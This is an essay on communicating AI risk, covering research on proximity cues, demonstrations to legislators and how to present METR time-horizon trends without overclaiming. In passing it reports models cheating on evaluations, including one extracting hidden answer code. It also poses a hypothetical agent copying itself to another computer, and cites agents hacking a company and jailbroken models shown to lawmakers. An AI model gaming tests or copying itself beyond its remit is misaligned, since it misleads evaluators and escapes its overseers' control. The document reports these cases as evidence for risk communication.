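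In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed opinion polls, correlational studies and experiments. They found that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby, so campaigns can often do little to make it feel closer. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. These findings contradicted common professional advice. For example, the Australian Psychological Society had recommended stressing local effects such as extra days of extreme heat, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023).

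Nobel and Hiscox think the review goes too far. They cite a test of 11 messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A message that made climate change feel closer did the most to raise belief that it is a threat, and one that connected people with future generations did the most to raise support for climate policy. Both results favor proximity cues, but they concern belief and policy support, and the review's main doubt was about action.

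Making a hazard feel close may not be enough to change what people do. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues that used two messages, one that made future effects feel imminent and one about what other people were doing. Neither message changed behaviour by itself, but people who received both said they had done more for the environment in the following weeks.

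Living with the hazard might also have more effect than reading about it. In *Rising Seas, Rising Concerns*, Reny, Reeves and Christenson (2022) use more than 519,000 survey responses and nearly 30,000 precinct voting returns to challenge the view that even direct experience of climate change has no lasting effect on opinion. They make this case only for sea-level rise, which is slow and stays in one place, unlike a storm that people can see coming and that is gone the next day.

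### Nearer dates for AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of whether people respond more strongly to AI when told it will arrive sooner. They randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast. Nearer dates generally did not increase worry about losing jobs or support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

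Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change what people wanted the government to do. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than the nearer ones. If that is right, a nearer date can make a warning less effective by making it less credible.

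The result is worth taking seriously because the study, with about 610 people in each group, had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.16 standard deviations. But the study asked about jobs, and people might respond differently to a date for a catastrophe.

### The As-If Machine

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to make unfamiliar hazards feel close by having people write about them. The topics were cuts to science funding and cyberattacks on satellites rather than AI danger, but most people have no more experience of these than of an AI catastrophe.

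The As-If Machine is a website where a person and several AI programs write a story about that person's life after an event that has not happened. The participant first fills in a form about their circumstances. One program uses the answers to write an opening, a second predicts how the event would affect the participant, and a third combines the two into a plot. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, a fourth program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

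In the science story, the participant had to wait 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. In the satellite story, an attack disrupted an ordinary day, and many participants wrote about being unable to pay by card or phone.

The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran one experiment on each topic, with 1,007 and 894 adults. About a third of each sample used the machine on the topic. Another third read a story written by experts, either about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment or about a satellite attack. The rest used the machine to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, which showed how much of the effect came from writing with AI on any subject. The table gives the machine's advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations.

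| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The machine made both hazards feel closer by nearly the same amount, including among people who disliked AI, but it substantially changed opinions only about satellites.

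Subtracting one row from another shows that the expert stories made the hazards feel about 0.44 and 0.52 standard deviations closer than unrelated writing did, more than half of the machine's gain. But people who read the science story supported science funding no more than people who had written about meeting a celebrity, so feeling closer to the issue apparently did not change their opinion.

Ashkinaze and colleagues think closeness changes opinions mainly when people have not already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity, and people's politics predicted their views on science funding better than their views on satellite cybersecurity. The machine raised support by 0.32 standard deviations over the expert story among participants who knew little about science funding, but it had almost no effect among the others.

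This is plausible, but the researchers also measured opinion differently in the two experiments. The first used only two questions, one about how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. A story about future cuts gives people little reason to change their answer to that question. The second experiment used seven questions, all about satellite security.

By October 2026, AI danger had been in the headlines for months, so in this respect it may be more like science funding than satellites. But few people have a settled opinion on how a government should test a frontier model. A third experiment, using an AI scenario, would show which comparison is better.

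The closeness results may also be weaker than they look. Participants spent six minutes imagining how funding cuts might affect them, then rated their agreement that they could "clearly imagine" it. Their agreement partly confirms that they had done the task. They answered all the questions straight afterwards, and nobody observed their behaviour. The closest measure was whether they said they would oppose politicians or ballot measures that cut satellite security funding. The machine raised these intentions by 0.41 standard deviations compared with the expert story.

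### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, spoke at Harvard University for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

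That rise makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose by only six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people who answered both times gave the same answer. The people who moved most were those who had heard least about the subject:

| How much people had heard before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
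|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This resembles the As-If Machine's larger effect on people who knew little about the topic, but the ten self-described experts are too few to show that experts became less worried.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Some may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to see. Soares and Kestin presented arguments rather than trying to make the danger feel personal, so the study is better evidence about persuasion than about proximity. The study did not record what anyone did afterwards.

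Other evidence suggests that a short message about AI risk can change opinions, at least briefly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that reading about AI risk shifted people's views of AI within one session. Describing AI in human terms made almost no difference.

### Risky for society, less so for me

People often think a hazard threatens others more than themselves. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 US adults how risky AI would be (*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Forty-nine percent called it very or extremely risky for society, 35 percent for the average American and 24 percent for themselves.

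Part of the 25-point gap between perceived risk to society and perceived risk to oneself may be accurate, though a supporter of proximity cues could see the whole gap as something a good campaign should remove. AI could damage elections or public trust without doing much harm to any one person, which would explain why people rated the risk to society above the risk to the average American.

The gap of about 11 points between respondents' answers about the average American and about themselves is harder to justify. The sample was nationally representative, so if everyone judged their own risk correctly, their answers about themselves should roughly match the risk to the average American. The two could still differ if a few people, such as translators, faced a very large risk and most faced a small one. Otherwise, many respondents were probably too optimistic about themselves.

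A disaster that killed everyone would kill the respondent too, so people who had only extinction in mind should have given the same answer to all three questions. Most of those who saw a greater risk to society than to themselves were therefore probably thinking of other harms, or had not applied the warning to their own lives.

Making a hazard feel close may not be necessary to win support for a policy. In the coastal study, people inside the flood zone became less worried about their own homes after seeing the map, but more likely to support increased flood insurance.

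### Demonstrations to legislators

Several organisations have tried to persuade legislators by showing them what AI can do. In 2025 the non-profit CivAI used public information and widely available tools to make fake emails, images and news stories about the people in its audience. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* reports that CivAI cloned the voice of a California assemblyman, Josh Lowenthal, with his permission, and that he called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". In February that year, researchers from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks in a congressional office building. The organiser said it was confident the event would help motivate Congress to legislate (Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025)).

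In April 2026 members of the House of Representatives tried AI models whose safeguards had been removed. Some left alarmed, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). A month later Anthropic showed the committee its Mythos model.

Nobody appears to have evaluated whether any of these demonstrations changed what legislators did. The evidence consists of remarks by organisers and by politicians who chose to attend. An advocate quoted in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* thought that meeting staff had mainly moved AI up their lists of priorities, but someone replied that many staffers are hired for their skill at "pretending that they're listening".

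The Mythos demonstration shows why alarm is a poor measure of success. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the committee, recalled that Anthropic's staff told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty accounts. He said that it did so and could then fix the weakness. He came away convinced that Congress had to act soon, but he wanted it to get the government access to such models for its own defence, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). He supported testing and guardrails, and said, "I don't think we should slow down." He may have held these views already. If the demonstration did influence him, it gave him reasons to want Anthropic's product used as well as reasons to fear it.

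Real incidents may be more persuasive. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, members of the House introduced a bill to let the government shut down risky AI models. The timing suggests that the hack prompted the bill, but legislators also use incidents to promote bills they already wanted.

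An organiser could test a demonstration quite cheaply by assigning offices to groups at random. Suppose 300 legislative offices agree to take part. A hundred see the demonstration, a hundred receive the same facts on paper, and a hundred wait until the next session. Researchers then count the bills each office supports and the questions its member asks at hearings. Comparing the first two groups would show whether seeing the demonstration has any effect beyond that of reading the facts. But with a hundred offices per group, the study would reliably detect only a fairly large difference, of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

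### How a true demonstration can mislead

Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to another computer in 2 percent of test runs. A team that runs the test 100 times has a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

of recording it at least once. If the team shows a senator only that recording, nothing in it is false, but the senator can't tell whether the agent does this in 2 percent of runs or in 90. A behaviour that occurs in 2 percent of runs may still matter a great deal, because a system that runs a million times a day would do it 20,000 times. The senator needs the rate in order to judge.

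A vivid cue can also direct attention to the wrong harm. Coastal residents already worry more about a hurricane's wind than its water, and a film of roofs blowing off would make that worse. Similarly, a politician who has heard a clone of their own voice may become determined to ban deepfakes but no more interested in whether companies can control their most capable models. That is a good result for someone worried about fraud, but not for someone worried about loss of control.

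In the As-If Machine's satellite experiment, 37 percent of substantive criticisms were that the story was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, some people became so absorbed in their own medical problem that they paid less attention to funding policy. The machine also sometimes invented details, such as a phone call to an aunt who had died. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use the machine to make a fabricated danger feel close, because it works from whatever scenario its operator supplies.

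### What an honest proximity cue requires

An honest cue makes a hazard feel only as close as the evidence supports. It has to be true of the person who receives it. The Australian bank's email named people's suburbs only where wildfires were a real danger. The same email might have got just as many clicks in a safe suburb, where it would have been misleading.

The sender should also say how often the event happens and under what conditions, including whether anyone had switched off the safeguards. The demonstration should show the same harm that the sender is warning about and that the proposed remedy would reduce. For example, a demonstration of bank theft is fair evidence for better computer security but provides little evidence about extinction.

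Including the less alarming possibilities may also make people trust the sender more. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *To Encourage Climate Action, Talk Up the Benefits of Adaptation*, people trusted scientists more when a forecast of sea-level rise included both a best and a worst case than when it included only the worst case or neither. However, people trusted scientists less when the scientists said that the damage was unpredictable. *Beyond the Blue Blob* (2021) recommends showing the effects of sea-level rise separately from those of a storm surge, because people may dismiss the many images that combine a high sea with the worst storm.

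An honest sender must also accept that a cue will sometimes reassure people. If a flood map calms residents whose homes should stay dry, they are correctly informed, as long as the map also shows what will happen to their roads.

The first requirement is especially hard to meet for AI. A bank can look up which customers live near the bush, but nobody can calculate how likely a particular household is to suffer from an AI system that escapes human control. Cyberattacks on hospitals have happened, so a hospital could honestly tell patients how one would affect their appointments, but a personal story about loss of control would have to be labelled as imagined.

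## How to show where AI capability is heading without overclaiming

Researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving, but nobody can calculate how close a household is to an AI catastrophe. A capability trajectory is the measured change in what AI systems can do over time, plus any projection from it. People who present one can easily overclaim by stating a danger, a trend or a date more firmly than the evidence allows.

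Overclaiming can discredit a warning about a real danger. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in September 2008, officials warned some residents that they faced "certain death" if they stayed. LeClerc notes that 40 percent of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders. Most of those who stayed lived, so they had good reason to think the warning was wrong, even though the storm was very dangerous. Their survival would not have contradicted a warning of a high chance of death.

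### Giving the odds

In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments with the road-salting game that LeClerc later used to study false alarms. Some players saw only the forecast overnight low, while others also saw the chance of frost. Those who saw the chance of frost were better at deciding when salting was worth the money, and they trusted the forecast more. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, players who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act, but those who also saw the chance of frost decided about as well as before.

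To decide whether to salt, the player needs to know the chance of frost as well as the forecast temperature. A forecast low of 34°F is above freezing, but the chance of frost might still be 30 percent, which would have been enough to justify salting in the later version of the game. LeClerc cites research showing that people already assume weather forecasts are uncertain, so a forecaster who gives a single figure leaves them to guess how far off it might be.

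The way a sender words the odds also affects how people respond. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain and the other as having a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described by how many people would die, 78 percent chose the gamble. A fair message about an AI model's performance on a task therefore gives both its success rate and its failure rate.

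### Ranges and trust

Some communicators leave out uncertainty because they fear losing trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone or with a statement of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

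A sender therefore loses little by writing "between 5 and 66 hours" and may lose more by calling the figure "somewhat uncertain". But the readers in these experiments judged facts about the present. Forecasts are less certain than current statistics, and people may react differently to a very wide range.

### Charts that people misread

The best-known picture of an uncertain forecast is the hurricane cone, a widening shape on a map that shows where a storm's centre will probably go. Forecasters draw it so that the centre stays inside about two-thirds of the time. Kenneth Broad and colleagues (2007) studied how people in Florida read the cone in 2004, when several hurricanes hit the state. Many people treated the thin line down the middle as the storm's path. Others assumed that everyone outside the cone was safe. The line for Hurricane Charley pointed to Tampa, and when the storm came ashore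 well south of there, some residents felt that the forecast had failed, although the storm had stayed inside the cone.

Broad and colleagues drew on news coverage and public comments, so their work shows how people misread the map but not how often. A chart of AI progress with a bold line through a shaded band is easy to misread in the same ways. A designer could leave out the central line or draw several possible paths that are equally bold.

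A chart's scale also affects how well people understand it. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, rather than equal amounts as on a linear scale, so steady doubling looks like a straight line. In 2020, Alessandro Romano and colleagues showed about 2,000 Americans the same Covid-19 deaths on one scale or the other. When asked to compare the number of deaths in two weeks, 84 percent of the linear group and 41 percent of the logarithmic group answered correctly. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions. The choice of scale affected how worried people were and which policies they preferred, but a Canadian experiment by Semra Sevi and colleagues found no effect on support for confinement.

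Neither a linear nor a logarithmic scale suits AI perfectly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at four minutes. By November 2026 the highest figure was 27 hours, about 400 times as long. On a linear chart 27 centimetres tall, GPT-4 would be less than a millimetre above the bottom, so several years of rapid growth would barely show. A logarithmic chart shows that growth, but many readers will underestimate how much larger the latest figures are. Romano and colleagues recommend using a linear chart, or at least showing both.

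### Doubling times, dates and effects

In experiments about Covid-19, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele found that people estimate growth better from a doubling time than from a daily percentage. Asking about time gained rather than infections prevented helped even more. Most people guessed far too low when asked how many infections a set of restrictions would prevent, but the typical answer was correct when they were asked how much time the restrictions would gain. For AI, this suggests giving the date by which a model might reach some level of capability, as well as the level it might reach by some date.

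A forecaster can also describe what a hazard will do instead of how strong it will be. Sally Potter and colleagues (2018) asked 1,364 New Zealanders to imagine a severe windstorm. Some read a warning about the wind itself, and others read about its likely effects. The second group saw a greater threat, felt more concerned and understood better what might happen, but were not significantly more likely to say they would protect themselves.

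This advice is risky to apply to AI. Forecasters know from past storms roughly what a given wind does to roofs and power lines, but nobody has comparable records linking AI test scores to damage. Without such records, someone who describes a vivid effect instead of reporting the score may be guessing.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, produces the most widely cited measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

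METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group made its earlier estimates. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It has each AI model try every task about six times and fits a curve to the results.

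The original curve treats a model's chance of success, *p*, as falling with the human time for the task, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* reflects how capable the model is, and *β* how sharply longer tasks reduce its chances. At the time horizon *p* is one-half, so the left side is zero and

*t* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

Suppose that halving the length of a task doubles a model's odds of success. A model with a 27-hour horizon, meaning a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of that length, would then have an 80 percent chance on tasks of about 7 hours and a 99 percent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A company that can check the work and try again may accept a 50 percent success rate. But if a single mistake would be expensive, the 16-minute figure would be more useful.

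The name "time horizon" also misleads people into thinking that a model works alone for 27 hours. The 27 hours is how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tested a model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

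### What the 27 hours leave out

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the group expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. The professionals start without background knowledge, as a new employee would. METR has also found that models do worse when people judge the whole result than when a computer checks it.

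The November update included work that requires judgement. When models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, but much less easily on choosing a good research question.

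Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian examined 228 tasks from the set METR used until May 2026. For 29 percent of them, METR had used an expert's estimate because it had no valid timings from people who had completed the task. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially.

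The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the blogger did not have the data to check.

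Measurement becomes harder as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, because few were long enough to distinguish the best models. Adding long tasks is expensive, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

Capable models also cheat on tests. In June, METR (2026) reported that one new model's score depended heavily on how evaluators counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. A sender who quotes a horizon for such a model should say how the evaluators counted those runs.

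### Has progress begun to level off?

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off, at least as plausibly as an exponential one. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

Later results allow a check. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passed close to GPT-5, its ceiling could not be much above four and a half hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the low end of the interval is above that ceiling.

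Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that companies began training models to do in 2024. The model's forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's figure, they would have reached about 10.5 hours by 20 November. METR reported a figure about two and a half times that. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because METR had changed its tasks, but the result is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

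Their specific forecasts have therefore failed so far, but their broader point still holds. They proved that a series of S-curves, each taking over as the last one levels off, can produce nearly exponential growth. On this account, rapid progress lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming. As with an epidemic, early data can't show where the ceiling is or rule one out. METR notes that small changes in the data would change the estimate enormously.

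Other evidence from 2026 suggests that progress sped up, including METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anyone who cites the finding should mention the redactions.

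Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that progress had sped up on three measures. These measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where companies have concentrated their efforts and computers can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

### The same models on real work

Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October the two best models met 65 percent of the marking criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard tests. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of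 its employees on any task.

Someone could honestly summarise these results as "AI scores 82 percent on real office work" or as "AI fails every real task", but either summary alone would mislead. A contract with 82 percent of its clauses right is far better than a blank page, but a lawyer still has to read all of it. Epoch is one small organisation that set its own standard, so its results may not apply to a hospital or a bank.

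*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger version of this objection. It compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on real work inside the companies. One extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80 percent success for 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

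The extrapolation probably accounts for part of this gap. METR's highest figure for public models in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and a model's horizon at 80 percent is always shorter, so the extrapolation had apparently overshot the benchmark. When Naam compared estimates for the same model, the gap shrank to a factor of 33. Even so, someone who hears "27 hours" and pictures an employee who can take over half a week's work will expect far too much.

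### From 27 hours to a message

News reports often drop these qualifications. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR had measured the length of tasks that models could complete, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't twice as good overall. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises posts that use the chart to suggest AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

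A fair message has to project the trend without hiding how much depends on the growth rate. If a horizon of *H* hours doubles every *D* months, then after 12 months it will be

*H* × 2^(12/*D*).

The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026. The last column follows Schonger and Sele in showing *when* the figure reaches a working month, counted as 160 hours.

| If horizons | November 2027 | Date of a 160-hour horizon |
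|---|---|---|
| Double every 3.6 months | About 270 hours | August 2027 |
| Double every 7 months | About 90 hours | May 2028 |
| Level off now | About 27 hours | None |

The first two rows differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of more than nine after two. The starting point also matters. METR's figure was about one hour in March 2025, and growth from there to 27 hours means one doubling every 4.2 months. Continuing at that pace would give about 200 hours by November 2027 instead of 270.

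Here is an overclaiming sentence of a common kind:

> AI is doubling in power every few months, so by the end of next year it will do the work of whole teams and nobody will be able to control it.

The sentence runs a measurement, a projection and a consequence together, and the reader can't tell that the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. A repaired version might read:

In November 2026, the best public AI model had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. The research group METR found that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, it will reach about 270 hours in November 2027. If doubling slows to every seven months, it will reach about 90 hours, and it could also stop rising. Models that can do longer tasks would be more useful to programmers and to hackers, but these figures do not measure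 whether people could still control them. The 270-hour projection will have been wrong if METR's highest figure for a public model is below 100 hours on 30 November 2027.

The 100-hour test leaves room for error. An error that affected the human times equally in both years would not change the measured growth. But METR will need new and longer tasks by then, and these could introduce a different error. If the 2027 figure were wrong by a factor of 2.3, a true horizon of 270 hours could appear as anything from about 120 to 620. A result below 100 would count against the fast projection even allowing for an error that large. A result of 150 would be weak evidence either way, because a true horizon of 90 could also appear as 150. If METR stopped publishing the figure, or its tasks became too easy to distinguish the best models, the sender should say that the test gave no usable result, not that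 the projection had come true.

The repaired message is several times as long as the original, and an editor may cut everything after the first paragraph. That is a good reason to put the measurement first, since it remains accurate on its own.

### Adding odds, and triggers for officials

The message still lacks a probability for each path. Probabilities helped players in the frost experiments, and without them readers may assume that the three paths are equally likely. Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast with probabilities in January 2026. She expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of it being above about 40.

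By March she thought this forecast was much too cautious, but in November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her original median. Horizons may have grown more slowly after the spring, or METR's harder tasks may have produced lower figures than the old ones would have. One forecast also isn't enough to judge whether her ranges are the right width, since about six in ten results should fall inside a range like hers. But because she gave numbers and a date, anyone can check both the forecast and her later doubts about it.

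Officials may be able to prepare without knowing which path AI capability will take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for and to agree in advance which observations would make them reconsider. It suggests, for example, that they reconsider if an AI system can complete a software project lasting several weeks by itself. Language models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

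A planner might set the trigger at a time horizon of 80 hours, meaning that AI succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks that take a person two working weeks. AI would reach that horizon in about May 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about October 2027 if it doubles every 7 months. An agency that needs a year to prepare would have to start now in either case. It could then spend less time arguing about the doubling rate and more on whether 50% success on well-defined tasks is the right trigger.

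### Which advice anyone has tested for AI

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these formats with figures on AI capability. The closest is the study by Menon and Zhang, in which nearer dates for AI that could replace workers generally did not make people more worried. The rest of the advice comes from weather, disease and public statistics, and each piece might work differently for AI:

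| Advice | Where the evidence comes from | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | Frost on roads | Players saw the result of every forecast; AI forecasts take months or years to resolve |
| Give a numerical range | Current facts and statistics | Ranges for AI forecasts are much wider |
| Avoid a bold central line | Hurricane maps | Forecasters can base a cone on many past storms |
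| Show a linear chart as well | Covid-19 deaths | A death is a harm in itself, and an hour of task length is not |
| Use doubling times and dates | Covid-19 cases | Scientists know why infections double |
| Describe the effects | Strong winds | Past storms show what a given wind does |

Even less evidence supports the advice to separate measurement from projection and to name a result that would prove the forecast wrong. The advice follows from how people ought to weigh evidence, but nobody seems to have tested whether it makes a warning about AI more persuasive, or whether readers take the admission of possible error as a reason to dismiss the warning.

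Researchers could test the repaired message against the overclaiming sentence by showing each to a different group. They would ask both groups how capable AI is now, how capable it will be in a year, how dangerous it is and how far they trust the sender. About 400 people in each group would be enough to detect a fairly small difference. The overclaim might well be more persuasive on the first day. The more useful comparison would come in December 2027, when the researchers could tell the same people what METR's figure turned out to be and ask whether they would believe the sender's next warning. They would need to recruit more than 800 people, because some would drop out over the year.
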